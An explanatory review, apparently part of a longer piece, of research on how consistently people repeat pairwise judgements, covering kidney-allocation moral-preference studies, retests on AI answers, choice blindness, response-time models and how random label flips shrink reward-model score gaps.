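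Spicer and colleagues' results are compatible with this. They used a few pairs in which one gamble was plainly better to identify inattentive participants, then left those pairs out of the main analysis. So their finding that choices got no closer to expected value concerns pairs where reasonable people can disagree.

When annotators compare two AI answers and only one contains a factual error, practice may help them notice it, and measuring their accuracy will show whether it has. If the answers differ only in tone or length, there may be no correct choice to check against. An annotator who becomes more consistent on such pairs may have a clearer idea of what they like, or may have started to pick the shorter answer every time.

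## How often do people reverse their judgements days later?

Most of the repeat judgements described so far came minutes or hours after the first. AI developers train on an annotator's choice long after it was made, so it matters whether the annotator would still make it a week later. Political surveys give some reason to doubt that they would. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by Philip Converse, which found that people's answers on several issues were almost unrelated to the answers they gave months earlier. Many of them seem to have had no opinion and answered only because someone asked. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

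The best evidence on pairwise comparisons over several days comes from two studies about who should receive a donated kidney. Researchers ran them to find out whether AI tools for decisions like this could safely learn from people's moral choices, which are usually collected only once.

### Ten sessions in two weeks

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, showed online participants pairs of imaginary patients and asked which one should get the only available kidney. Each session had 60 pairs, and there were ten sessions, on five days a week for two weeks. Six of the pairs came back in every session. The researchers expected nearly everyone to agree on three of them and chose the other three to divide people. To make the repeats hard to spot, they varied which patient was on the left and the order of the facts. This is one of the divisive pairs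 from their second, larger experiment:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 25 | 20 |
| Elderly dependants | 2 | 1 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 7 |
| Weekly hours of work after the transplant | 10 | 30 |
| Weight | Normal | Overweight |

Boerstler and colleagues measured response stability, the share of a person's answers to a pair that match their most common answer. Someone who chose patient A eight times out of ten has a stability of 80%, or an instability of 20%. The lowest possible stability is 50%.

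Instability is closer to the error rate $e$ in the simple error model than to a reversal rate. In that model, reversals are almost twice as common as errors when errors are rare. If we compare every two of that person's ten answers, 16 of the 45 comparisons (36%) show a reversal.

Average stability was 99% or higher in both experiments on the pairs that people agreed about. In the first experiment, which had 19 participants after exclusions, only one pair truly divided people, with 90% stability. In the second, which had 52, stability on the three divisive pairs was between 86% and 88%. The paper's abstract reports 10–18% instability on controversial pairs, but the figures for individual pairs range only from 10% to 14%.

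We can estimate reversal rates from the average stability $m$, its variance across people $v$, and the number of answers $n$ that each person gave to the pair:

$$\text{reversal rate} = \frac{2n}{n-1}\,\bigl[m(1-m) - v\bigr]$$

For the pair in the table, $m$ is 0.858, $v$ is 0.020 and $n$ is 20 (two answers in each of ten sessions), which gives a reversal rate of 21%. The rates for the other two divisive pairs are 20% and 18%. These figures are approximate because not everyone completed all ten sessions.

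Individuals varied widely around the averages. On the pair in the table, 20 people never changed their answer, while nine gave their usual answer less than 70% of the time. Only five of the 52 participants were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

Repeated answers also make it possible to tell whether a split comes from wavering individuals or a divided group, which was unclear from the Vienna students' choices between London and Paris. On another of the kidney pairs, 53% of all answers favoured patient A. If every participant had chosen A with a probability of 53% each time, average stability would have been about 59%. Actual stability was 86%, so the near-even split came mainly from people who disagreed with one another but were fairly consistent themselves.

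Wrong clicks explain little of the instability. In the second experiment, people were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in less than 2% of cases. The amount of information doesn't explain it either, because one of the easy pairs differed on all five facts and still had a stability of 99%.

Close calls are a better explanation. Boerstler and colleagues used a Bradley–Terry model to estimate how much weight each participant gave to each fact, then calculated a score for every patient. On the divisive pairs, people's answers were less stable when the two patients' scores were closer (a rank correlation of 0.54). This evidence is partly circular, though, because the weights came from all of a person's answers, including those to the repeated pairs. Giving different answers to a pair would itself pull the two scores together.

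### A larger study

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, avoided that circularity by estimating the weights only from pairs they didn't repeat. People's judgements were still less stable when the scores were close.

Their study had up to five sessions, on average 45 hours apart, and described each patient by eight facts. It repeated six pairs, two at each of three levels of difficulty. In the two easiest pairs, seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the next two, two facts favoured each patient and the other four were equal. In the last two, four facts favoured each patient. The 404 people with at least three valid sessions had an average instability of between 6% and 20%, depending on the pair, and were more stable on the two easiest pairs than on the other four. A reversal rate can't be lower than the instability for the same pair,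 so it must have been at least 20% on the least stable pair.

Keswani and colleagues showed each of these pairs twice per session, as Boerstler and colleagues did in their second experiment. Birnbaum's true-and-error model requires this kind of data to separate errors from changes of mind. But both teams combined all of a person's answers into a single figure. Twenty answers allow 190 comparisons between two answers, and only ten of those are within the same session. The published rates therefore mostly describe changes across days, but we can't subtract the reversals that would have happened within minutes anyway. Those reversals could make up a large share, since breaks between days added no inconsistency in Spicer and colleagues' gambling experiment.

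### Changing the rule or just wavering?

Each session also contained more than 40 pairs that were not repeated, and both teams used them to look for changes in how people decided. They fitted a separate statistical model to each session's answers and checked how often two models made the same prediction. Boerstler and colleagues compared predictions for every possible pair of patients, 5.76 million in the second experiment.

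| Models compared | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 81% | 80% |
| Different people | 75% | 73% |
| Simulated person with a fixed rule | 88% | 89% |

Two models of the simulated person differ only because each learns from about 60 answers. Two models of a real person differed more, and Boerstler and colleagues take this as evidence that participants changed how they decided.

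That doesn't follow, because the simulated person never made a mistake. Someone with a fixed rule who makes occasional errors would also produce different models, since each model would learn from a different set of errors. The table may also understate how much people agree with themselves. The models used to compare different people each learned from all of one person's sessions, so they were more accurate than the single-session models in the first row.

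Keswani and colleagues corrected the agreement between two session models for chance. If $p_{obs}$ is the share of pairs on which the models agree and $p_{exp}$ is the share expected by chance, then

$$\text{model stability} = \frac{p_{obs} - p_{exp}}{1 - p_{exp}}$$

Two models that agree on 85% of pairs, when chance would give 50%, have a model stability of 0.70.

Model stability was lower when the two sessions were further apart. This is better evidence of real change than low agreement alone, because random errors should lower stability as much after one day as after eight. But the effect is small, with a rank correlation of −0.12 between gap length and stability. The calculation also pools all participants, so part of the effect could come from people who left longer gaps being less consistent to begin with.

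To see what was changing, the researchers measured how many facts each person seemed to rely on. If $w_k$ is the share of a person's decisions that the model attributes to fact $k$, then

$$\text{entropy} = -\sum_k w_k \ln w_k$$

Entropy is 0 for someone who uses one fact, 0.69 for someone who uses two equally, and 2.08 for someone who uses all eight equally. The researchers then split participants at the median of response stability and again at the median of model stability:

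| Answers to repeated pairs | Session models | People | Facts used over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Few at first, then fewer |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | More at first, then fewer |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Many throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Most of all, with shifting weights |

So the people with stable answers tended to simplify, relying more and more on the fact that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues point out that this could be fatigue or a preference becoming clearer, and that a developer would want to learn from a clearer preference but ignore the effects of fatigue. We can't tell which it was from the choices alone.

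Entropy would also fall if people kept the same rule but made fewer mistakes, because random errors make a model assign some weight to facts that the person ignores. As we saw, practice can reduce mistakes.

Participants who finished all five sessions also rated how much each fact had influenced them. Those with stable answers reported using more facts than their choices suggested. Either they didn't realise how simple their decision rule had become, or the models didn't detect facts that mattered only occasionally.

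Some of the group labels may also depend on how many sessions people completed. A person's overall model stability is the sum of the agreement values between consecutive sessions, so someone with five sessions has four values added up, while someone with three has only two. The paper mentions no adjustment for this, and without one, people who completed fewer sessions would tend to end up in the groups with unstable models.

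People with unstable judgements were harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network for each person on 80% of their answers and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose judgements were unstable on both measures than for people whose judgements were stable on both. They also trained a version of GPT-2, an early language model, on everyone's answers together. It did worse than the personal models for all four groups, and its gap between the most and least stable people was 5 points.

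Better training couldn't remove all of that difference. If someone departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, even a model that always predicts their usual answer will be wrong about 20% of the time.

Drift would make prediction errors grow with time. For people who were unstable on both measures, models trained on the first, third or fourth session got significantly worse over the questions that followed, and the result for the second session was borderline. The growth was modest, however, and most of the prediction error for this group was present from the start. For models trained on the first session, the paper's regression implies an initial error rate of about 24% for this group, rising by about 3 points with each tenfold increase in the number of questions since training.

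### The people who left

Of the 1,410 people who took part in the larger study, 1,227 remained after the attention checks. The main results come from the 404 people (29% of those who started) who had at least three valid sessions. Of these, 318 had at least four and 132 had all five.

People who return for a third 22-minute session about kidney patients are probably more careful than people who don't, so the true instability of the original group may be higher. The error could be large. Suppose the 404 who stayed had an average instability of 13%. If the 823 others who passed the checks would have averaged 25%, the figure for everyone would be 21%. If they would have averaged 10%, it would be 11%.

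The researchers already had the data to test whether people who left after one complete session were less consistent from the start than those who stayed. Both groups had answered each of the six repeated pairs twice in their first session, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

Attrition could also affect the finding about simplification. If people with simple rules found the task easier and were more likely to continue, average entropy would fall from session to session even if nobody changed their rule.

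Two exclusions probably also lowered the reversal rates. Keswani and colleagues removed whole sessions with a failed attention check. They also dropped answers with unusual response times, and slow answers are more often unstable. Both steps make sense for studying moral preferences, but a company that buys annotations may not apply these filters. Boerstler and colleagues lost fewer people (they kept 63% of recruits in each experiment), but their samples were small and mostly American.

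### Asking again about AI answers

Evidence about AI answers is much thinner. The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had only ten participants. They compared answers to questions that they themselves had asked ChatGPT. For each question, a model wrote one answer with access to facts about the person and one without. The participants had first said whether one answer was slightly or much better:

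| First judgement | Same side three days later | Share | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 59% | 41–74% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 74% | 60–84% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68% | 57–77% |

These intervals are too narrow because they treat the 75 repeats as independent when they come from ten people. One very decisive or very erratic person could shift the total noticeably. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the 75 repeats carry about as much information as 45 independent ones, and the interval for the total widens to about 53–80%.

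People were more consistent about strong preferences than weak ones, which fits the kidney studies. But the difference of 15 percentage points has an interval from about −7 to 37, so it could be due to chance. The scale may also have contributed to the difference. None of the 75 first judgements was a tie, but people could choose "about the same" the second time, which didn't count as staying on the same side. That answer was only one step away from "slightly better" but two from "much better".

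The researchers picked pairs of answers that differed substantially, but some changes in judgement may still have been reasonable. In one question from the paper, a person asks when to set aside time for a presentation due the next day. Three days later, that person knows how the presentation went and may judge the advice differently.

Guessing could also explain the 68%, as could errors and changes of mind. Ignoring ties, people would match their earlier judgements that often if they had firm preferences about 36% of the pairs and guessed on the other 64%. Ghafouri and colleagues consider it essential to distinguish such guesses from weak preferences. They think it can be defensible to train on the choices of someone who weakly prefers an answer, for example in 75% of contexts, whereas a non-attitude, where the person has no preference, contains nothing to learn.

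### A steadier result for similarity

People did better when they judged how similar two AI answers were. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight annotators to rate pairs of answers from 1 (as different as two answers to the question could be) to 5 (nearly identical). The annotators rated overall similarity in one round and, a day later, rated meaning and form separately. In each round, each annotator saw three pairs again with left and right swapped, after at least 12 other items.

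| Rating | Exactly the same on repeat | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Overall similarity | 16 of 24 | 0.33 |
| Form | 18 of 24 | 0.25 |
| Meaning | 19 of 24 | 0.21 |

No rating moved by more than one point. If the annotators had picked from the five ratings at random with equal probability, only 52% of their second ratings would have been within one point of the first. The annotators also agreed with themselves much more than with one another. Two people rating the same pair for meaning were within one point of each other 82% of the time.

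However, the repeats came minutes later, when people may still have remembered the pair. The rounds were a day apart, but the annotators answered a different question on the second day, so the gap doesn't show whether their judgements would last a day. Similarity judgements may also be easier to repeat than preferences, because annotators don't have to decide whether they care more about detail or brevity. Finally, Qiu and colleagues cite a one-point change as a sign of stability, while in the three-day retest a one-point change from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted against stability.

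### Failing to notice a swapped choice

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people object when they are credited with choosing an answer they rejected, as we might expect if their preferences were firm. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of short answers from a public dataset of AI conversations. After half of the choices, a page showed the chosen answer alone and asked the person to justify it. On four of those ten pages, the software secretly showed the rejected answer instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

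Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps and missed the other 91% (95% interval 86–94%). Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiment, which swapped photographs of faces, participants missed 87% of the swaps. In Wu's study, 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of their swaps, so the 18 detections came from 11 people.

One participant preferred an answer that explained how the name "morning star" for Lucifer might come from the planet Venus. When the page then showed the other answer, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet, the participant justified it by praising its "specific and accurate information".

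But only 42 of the 200 justifications drew on the answer displayed on the page. Another 69 drew on the answer the person had originally chosen, and 71 were too vague to trace ("Good response. I like it"). The 69 made up 62% of the 111 justifications for missed swaps that could be traced to one answer. The people who wrote them may have worked from memory without reading the page closely, which would suggest that they had a reason for their original choice.

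The test for noticing was also strict. A swap counted as detected only if the participant stated in their justification that the displayed answer was not the one they had chosen. Criticising that answer was not enough. Nine people never objected during the task but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Some pairs may also have been easy to confuse, since the minimum difference between the two texts was only a little more than a tenth of their characters.

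The 91% is therefore the share of swaps that people didn't object to. It isn't the share of choices that they would reverse, because Wu never asked anyone to judge the same pair again and lists that as future work. In earlier experiments that Wu cites, the false choice after a swap between faces influenced which face people preferred later, so accepting a swap may sometimes change the preference itself.

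### Why the rates are not comparable

It would be easy to put these percentages side by side and conclude that people are steadier about kidneys than about chatbots. But the percentages measure different things, and random answers would score differently on each of them:

| Study | Time between answers | What counts as consistent | Result | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boerstler and colleagues, divisive pairs | Minutes to two weeks | Matching the person's most common answer | 86–90% | 59–62% |
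| Keswani and colleagues, all repeated pairs | Minutes to about eight days | Matching the person's most common answer | 80–94% | 62–66% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Three days | Preferring the same side twice | 68% | 50% or less |
| Qiu and colleagues | Minutes | Giving exactly the same rating | 67–79% | 20% |
| Wu | No second answer | Pointing out a swap | 9% | Not applicable |

In the kidney studies, the score for random answers depends on how many times each pair is shown. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would match their own most common answer 66% of the time on average if they saw a pair six times, but 59% if they saw it 20 times. People who complete fewer sessions therefore look slightly more consistent than they are, especially if they are close to guessing.

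The choice of pairs matters at least as much. In the second experiment by Boerstler and colleagues, average stability was 93% across all six repeated pairs but about 87% on the three divisive ones. With more easy pairs, the overall figure could have been 97%. Pairs of AI answers vary just as much in how easy they are to judge. A pair in which one answer contains an obvious factual error should produce few reversals, while two good answers that differ in tone could produce many. None of these studies drew its repeated pairs at random from the comparisons that a company would give its annotators, so we can't use them to estimate the reversal rate in a real training dataset.

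Converting the kidney results into the chance that two judgements match gives the fairest comparison we can make. On the three divisive pairs, that chance is about 79–82%, compared with 68% for judgements of AI answers after three days. The difference could be real, since it is easier to make a mistake when reading two long answers than when reading a short table of facts. But the wider interval for the AI answers reaches 80%, and the participants judging them could declare a tie, which the kidney participants could not.

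## What does response time reveal about consistency?

Response time is the time between the display of a pair and the answer. It can be recorded with the first answer, whereas repeating a pair requires a second one. If people hesitate over the choices they later reverse, developers could use response time to spot unstable judgements without repeating pairs. In the kidney studies, slow answers were more often unstable.

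### Why close calls take longer

The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model, which treats a choice between A and B as a running tally of evidence:

1. The tally starts at zero, halfway between a threshold at $+a$ (choose A) and a threshold at $-a$ (choose B).
2. While the person considers the options, the tally drifts towards the better one. Its speed, $d$, is the difference between the person's values for A and B.
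3. Random noise pushes the tally up and down along the way.
4. The person answers as soon as the tally reaches a threshold.

If A is much better than B, the drift carries the tally to the right threshold quickly. If the two are nearly equal, the tally wanders for longer and noise often carries it to the wrong threshold. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the formulas for the probability of choosing A and the mean decision time:

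$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2ad}}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{a\,\tanh(ad)}{d}$$

Here tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. When $d$ is zero, the mean time is $a^2$. Recorded response times are longer than $T$ because people also need time to read the options and click.

The threshold $a$ measures caution. This table compares a hasty person ($a = 1$) with a careful one ($a = 2$), in units where the variance of the noise grows by 1 per second:

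| Difference $d$ | Hasty: chooses A | Hasty: mean time | Hasty: reversal rate | Careful: chooses A | Careful: mean time | Careful: reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 s | 50% | 50% | 4.00 s | 50% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 s | 39% | 88% | 3.05 s | 21% |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 s | 21% | 98% | 1.93 s | 4% |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 s | 4% | over 99.9% | 1.00 s | under 0.1% |

Each person reverses their slower choices more often, because a small difference between the options makes a choice both slower and more likely to be reversed. The slowness itself doesn't cause the reversals. If a developer hurried the careful person into using the lower threshold, their reversal rate at $d = 0.5$ would rise from 21% to 39%.

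The choice formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a score difference of $2ad$. We therefore can't use choices alone to distinguish a careful person with a weak preference from a hasty person with a strong one. The careful person at $d = 0.5$ and the hasty person at $d = 1$ both choose A 88% of the time, but the careful person takes about 3 seconds and the hasty person takes about 0.8 seconds.

A single response time is weak evidence, though. The hasty person's times have a standard deviation of 0.82 seconds when the options are equal and 0.58 seconds when $d = 1$. The two means are only 0.24 seconds apart, so the two sets of times overlap heavily.

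### Do people reverse their slow answers?

Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, analysed two experiments in which people faced every choice twice. In the first, 39 people made 138 choices between a sure amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes, then repeated them in a new order. In the second, 41 people chose between $25 now and a larger sum 7 to 200 days later. The second group had to answer within 3 seconds, while the first had no time limit.

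| Choice | First answer, later repeated | First answer, later reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Sure amount or gamble | 1.40 s | 2.36 s |
| Money now or later | 1.17 s | 1.36 s |

The time limit may have reduced the difference in the second experiment by cutting off the longest hesitations.

Konovalov and Krajbich found that people were still more likely to later reverse their slow choices, even after controlling for the estimated difference in value between the options. The simplest drift-diffusion model doesn't predict this, because for the same person and pair, the accumulated evidence takes just as long on average to reach the wrong threshold as the right one.

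Konovalov and Krajbich suggest two explanations. The same pair may be harder on one attempt than on another, so a slow answer reflects difficulty that the estimated values don't capture. Or the tally may start closer to the kind of option a person usually picks, such as the gamble. It then has to move further to reach a choice that goes against their habit, which takes longer.

A second analysis gives an idea of how useful response time would be as a filter. The researchers split each person's answers into a faster and a slower half and checked how many in each half agreed with a model fitted to all of that person's choices. For the gambles, 89% of the faster answers and 80% of the slower ones agreed. The differences were similar for choices between money now and money later (79% and 71%) and in an experiment on sharing money (94% and 88% on one set of questions, 96% and 90% on another).

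Discarding the slower half of the gambling answers would therefore remove about 65% of the inconsistent ones, but also 47% of the consistent ones. Most of the discarded answers would be close calls, which a developer may need in order to learn where people are nearly indifferent.

Times were more useful for measuring how strong a preference was. In another experiment, 61 people could accept or refuse a coin toss that would win them $12 or lose them $7.50. Forty-four refused, and we can't tell from their choices alone who disliked losses most. But those who refused faster tended to show a stronger dislike of losses over the whole experiment (a rank correlation of 0.43).

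These decisions took only 1 to 3 seconds on average. Konovalov and Krajbich warn that the results may not extend to slower, more complex decisions, where a long response time could reflect careful reasoning instead of near-indifference.

### Separating real loops from noise

Researchers can also use response times to check whether circular choices are more than errors. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) starts from the problem that the option a person picks more often isn't always the one they prefer.

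Suppose someone answers the same pair 100 times. On 60 occasions X seems better to them by 1 point, and on the other 40 Y seems better by 2 points. They choose X 60% of the time, but on average Y seems better by 0.2 points. We can't see this from the choices alone. If larger differences lead to faster answers, however, the answers for Y will be faster than those for X.

The test therefore accepts that a person prefers X only if they have chosen X at least as often as Y within every possible time limit. If $p$ is the share of answers that favour X, and $F_X(t)$ is the share of those answers that take no longer than $t$ seconds, the condition is

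$$p\,F_X(t) \geq (1-p)\,F_Y(t) \quad \text{for every } t$$

In the example, the 40 fastest answers all favour Y, so the test doesn't accept a preference for X. It doesn't accept one for Y either, because X is ahead across all 100 answers.

The method assumes that errors average out to zero and that a stronger momentary preference produces a faster answer. The errors can be skewed and can differ from pair to pair. If the test indicates that someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, then errors of this kind can't explain the cycle.

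Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to two existing experiments with simple lotteries. Each lottery offered one prize with a stated probability. They looked at every ring of options, meaning a sequence of three or more options that returns to the first.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 60 | 30 |
| Answers per pair | 12 in each of four conditions | 20 |
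| Choices with an accepted preference | 57% | 77% |
| Rings with an accepted preference on every pair | 21% | 54% |
| Share of those rings that were loops | 19% | 14% |

The researchers also counted all the loops in people's majority choices, whether or not each preference passed the test. The test confirmed 19% of these loops in the first experiment and 40% in the second. The others could be real or the result of noise.

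The mathematical result assumes that we know a person's true distribution of response times, but 12 or 20 answers give only a rough estimate of it. Suppose someone tosses a coin for every answer, and their response times are unrelated to the outcome. If we applied the condition directly to 12 of their answers, we would accept a preference for one option or the other 45% of the time, or 35% of the time with 20 answers. A quarter of this person's triads with three accepted preferences would be loops.

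Alós-Ferrer and colleagues smoothed the times before applying the condition, so their chance rates could differ. Still, some of the confirmed loops may be due to chance. The form of the most common loops is evidence that others are real. In these loops, people accepted a series of slightly smaller prizes in return for slightly better odds, then accepted much worse odds for a much larger prize, which brought them back to the start. Choosing by coin toss would produce loops in the opposite direction just as often.

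This test would be hard to use on AI preference data, because it needs many answers from the same person to the same pair.

### What else makes an answer slow?

People judging AI answers spend most of their response time reading, as the workers did with the web pages in Hui and Berberich's experiment. At 240 words a minute, two 60-word answers take 30 seconds to read and two 300-word answers take two and a half minutes. Comparing those totals would not reveal a couple of seconds of hesitation.

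Length can also change the preference itself. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) found that people rated longer AI answers higher. A person may therefore take a long time to judge a pair with one long answer, even though they clearly prefer that answer. An analyst who relied on total response time would wrongly conclude that the preference was weak.

The main experiment compared text with speech. Its 94 participants each used only one format to rate pairs of answers from the PRISM dataset. Each pair took an average of 79 seconds as text and 136 seconds as audio. Audio took longer partly because participants had to play each recording in full before they could skip around.

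The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly. For the average of about nine raters, it was 0.74 for text and 0.81 for audio (p = 0.12). For a single rater, it was 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio (p = 0.09). Neither difference was statistically significant, so people took 72% longer over audio without a detectable loss of reliability. These figures measure agreement between people, and the experiment didn't test whether anyone would give the same judgement twice.

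The two groups also often preferred different answers. The same answer had the higher average rating in text and audio for only 53 of the 100 pairs, about what we would expect by chance.

Practice also makes response time harder to interpret, because people get faster as they go along. In *Stochastic choice and imperfect judgments of line lengths*, Duffy and Smith (2023) paid 119 people to pick the longer of two lines, a task that let them study errors without having to guess what people prefer. Each person made 120 choices and could see only one line at a time, but could switch between the lines as often as they liked. The lines differed in length by 1 to 40 pixels.

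Wrong answers took longer than right ones, even after Duffy and Smith allowed for the difference in length and each person's speed. But this gap narrowed over the series. Their regressions imply that by the last choice it was between about a sixth and two fifths of its original size, depending on whether the model allows for each person's tendency to favour one side.

Accuracy also fell by about 3.5 percentage points over the series. People therefore got faster without finding the task easier, and a developer would have been wrong to take their speed as a sign of clearer judgements.

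Extra effort didn't help either. In half of the trials, the longest line was worth $20 instead of $10. People looked back and forth more often and took longer on these trials, but they were no more accurate.

Inattention can make response times shorter or longer. Someone who clicks without reading produces the short times that the drift-diffusion model associates with strong preferences, but may reverse half their answers when the pairs are repeated. A long time can look like a difficult choice when the person had only left the screen. In annotation data, both the fastest and the slowest answers could therefore be less reliable than those in between.

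Differences between people can even flip the relationship between response time and consistency. The careful person in the first table is slower than the hasty one at every value of $d$ but never reverses choices more often. If we pooled their answers, slow answers could look more consistent than fast ones, although the opposite is true for each person. It is therefore safer to compare an answer with the same person's other answers, preferably to pairs of similar length at a similar stage of the task.

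### Can response times improve a reward model?

Response times could be most useful for strong preferences, where choices reveal little about strength. If two options differ by 2 for the hasty person, they choose the better one 98.2% of the time; if the options differ by 3, they do so 99.8% of the time. In 1,000 answers to each pair, we would expect about 18 contrary answers to the first and 2 or 3 to the second. The mean decision time is almost a third shorter for the second pair, at 0.33 seconds compared with 0.48.

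Sawarni and colleagues use this to estimate the scores in a reward model. Let $Y$ be 1 if the person chooses A and −1 if they choose B. With a threshold of 1, the drift-diffusion formulas give

$$d = \frac{E[Y]}{E[T]}$$

The difference in value is the average choice divided by the average time. But most pairs in a training dataset appear only once, so another model has to estimate the average time for each pair. If that estimate is 25% too high, the estimated difference in value is 20% too low.

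To reduce this problem, the method first makes a rough estimate of the difference, $\hat d_0$, from choices alone, and estimates the mean decision time, $\hat t$. It then trains the final reward model to minimise

$$\bigl(Y - (T-\hat t)\,\hat d_0 - d\,\hat t\,\bigr)^2$$

The middle term corrects for the error in the estimated time $\hat t$. Suppose the true difference is 1, $\hat t$ is 25% too high and the rough estimate of the difference is 0.9. The final estimate is then 0.98, compared with 0.80 without the correction. The remaining 2% error is the product of the 20% error in the uncorrected estimate and the 10% error in the rough estimate.

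Sawarni and colleagues tested their method only on simulated choices and response times. In the most realistic test, they used pictures from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of AI-generated images, and treated the scores from an existing reward model, PickScore, as the true preferences. They then simulated choices and times with the drift-diffusion model. Their method, which uses response times as well as choices, estimated the scores more accurately than training on choices alone.

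In another simulation, with 2,000 pairs and an unknown threshold, the method reduced the mean squared error of the scores by 29% at the lowest threshold tested and by 50% at the highest. When the researchers used the estimated scores to pick the better option in new pairs, the value lost through wrong picks fell by less, 15% at the lowest threshold and 18% at the highest. These simulations assume that people behave exactly as the drift-diffusion model predicts, so they are weak evidence about real annotators.

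The method also assumes that everyone has the same reward function, unless the data include enough information about each person to account for their differences. Analysts must also subtract the time people spend reading and clicking from the response time. Sawarni and colleagues argue that an error in this subtraction has only a small, second-order effect on the scores.

That doesn't seem to follow from their formula. Suppose the true difference is 1, the mean decision time is 0.76 seconds, and every recorded time includes another 0.76 seconds of reading. The estimated mean time $\hat t$ then doubles along with the recorded times, so the correction averages zero and the estimated difference falls to 0.5. The correction helps when the estimate of the mean time is wrong, but not when the recorded times are too long. With AI answers, the leftover reading time would probably also vary from pair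 to pair, which could put the scores in the wrong order.

Other researchers have tried less restrictive models. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) proposes an estimator that also works with generalisations of the drift-diffusion model and some alternatives to it. In *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined response times from 30 people choosing mobile phone contracts with eye-tracking data on which features they looked at. They report that using both produced models closer to people's actual preferences. But comparing a few features of a contract is a much more controlled task than reading two AI answers.

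In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) assume only that faster answers tend to go with stronger preferences within a group of similar comparisons, such as one annotator's answers to texts of similar length. They use no formula for time. Instead, they sort the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and train the reward model to give the faster ones larger score differences.

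Suppose a group contains one fast and one slow comparison, and the reward model gives the chosen answers leads of $s_1$ and $s_2$ over the rejected ones. The method adds an imaginary comparison with a lead of zero at the end of the ranking, so that the reward model also learns which answer won. Training then maximises the probability

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1} \times \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}$$

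If the fast comparison has a lead of 1.7 and the slow one 0.5, this probability is 42%. If the leads are swapped, it falls to 17%, so training favours a larger lead for the fast comparison. With only one comparison in the group, the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on simulated choices and times from five groups that answered at different speeds. It needed only 61–83% of the data to match a Bradley–Terry model trained on all of it. On the full data, using the times raised accuracy only from 76.3% to 77.7% when the choices and times came from a drift-diffusion model. When the method ranked all the times together instead of within groups, the differences in speed between groups reduced accuracy to 69.9%, worse than ignoring the times.

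They then used real response times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared AI answers. The time-based version performed poorly on this data, even though it grouped the comparisons by annotator and text length.

The method did work with a different measure of preference strength, agreement among the four annotators who judged each pair. Using this measure raised the reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley–Terry. Using annotators' own statements of whether their preference was slight or clear raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

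The poor result for response times may be due to other tasks included in the recorded times. The MultiPref annotators also had to rate the strength of their preference, judge the answers on several qualities and justify their choices. The experiment shows that these recorded times were not useful, but not whether the time spent choosing between the two answers would have been.

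## What do inconsistent judgements do to a reward model?

A reward model learns from labels, which record which of two answers an annotator preferred. The damage from wrong labels depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. If annotators sometimes click the wrong answer at random, their mistakes tend to cancel out as the data grow. If they keep choosing the longer answer, more data strengthens the reward model's bias towards length.

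### Random flips shrink the gaps between scores

Suppose the true score of answer A is higher than that of answer B by $d$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people mean to choose A with probability $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$. Now suppose they click the wrong answer with probability $\varepsilon$, whichever one they meant to choose. The share of labels that favour A is then

$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(d) + \varepsilon\,(1-\sigma(d))$$

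A reward model that fits these labels learns the gap that would produce the share $q$ without any wrong clicks:

$$\hat d = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

With a true gap of 2, people mean to choose A 88% of the time. A flip rate of 20% lowers A's share of the labels to 73%, so the learned gap is only 0.99. Even if everyone meant to choose A, a fifth of the labels would still go to B, so the learned gap can't exceed ln 4, or about 1.39, however many people answer this pair.

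| True gap | Learned with 10% flips | Learned with 20% flips | Learned with 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.32 | 0.39 |
| No limit | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

As long as the flip rate is below 50%, the better answer still wins most of the labels for its pair. If every pair of answers appears equally often, enough data will also give the correct order of all the answers. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, under an assumption about annotators' errors that the Bradley–Terry model satisfies, a reward model that agrees closely with noisy labels also agrees with the true order with high probability.

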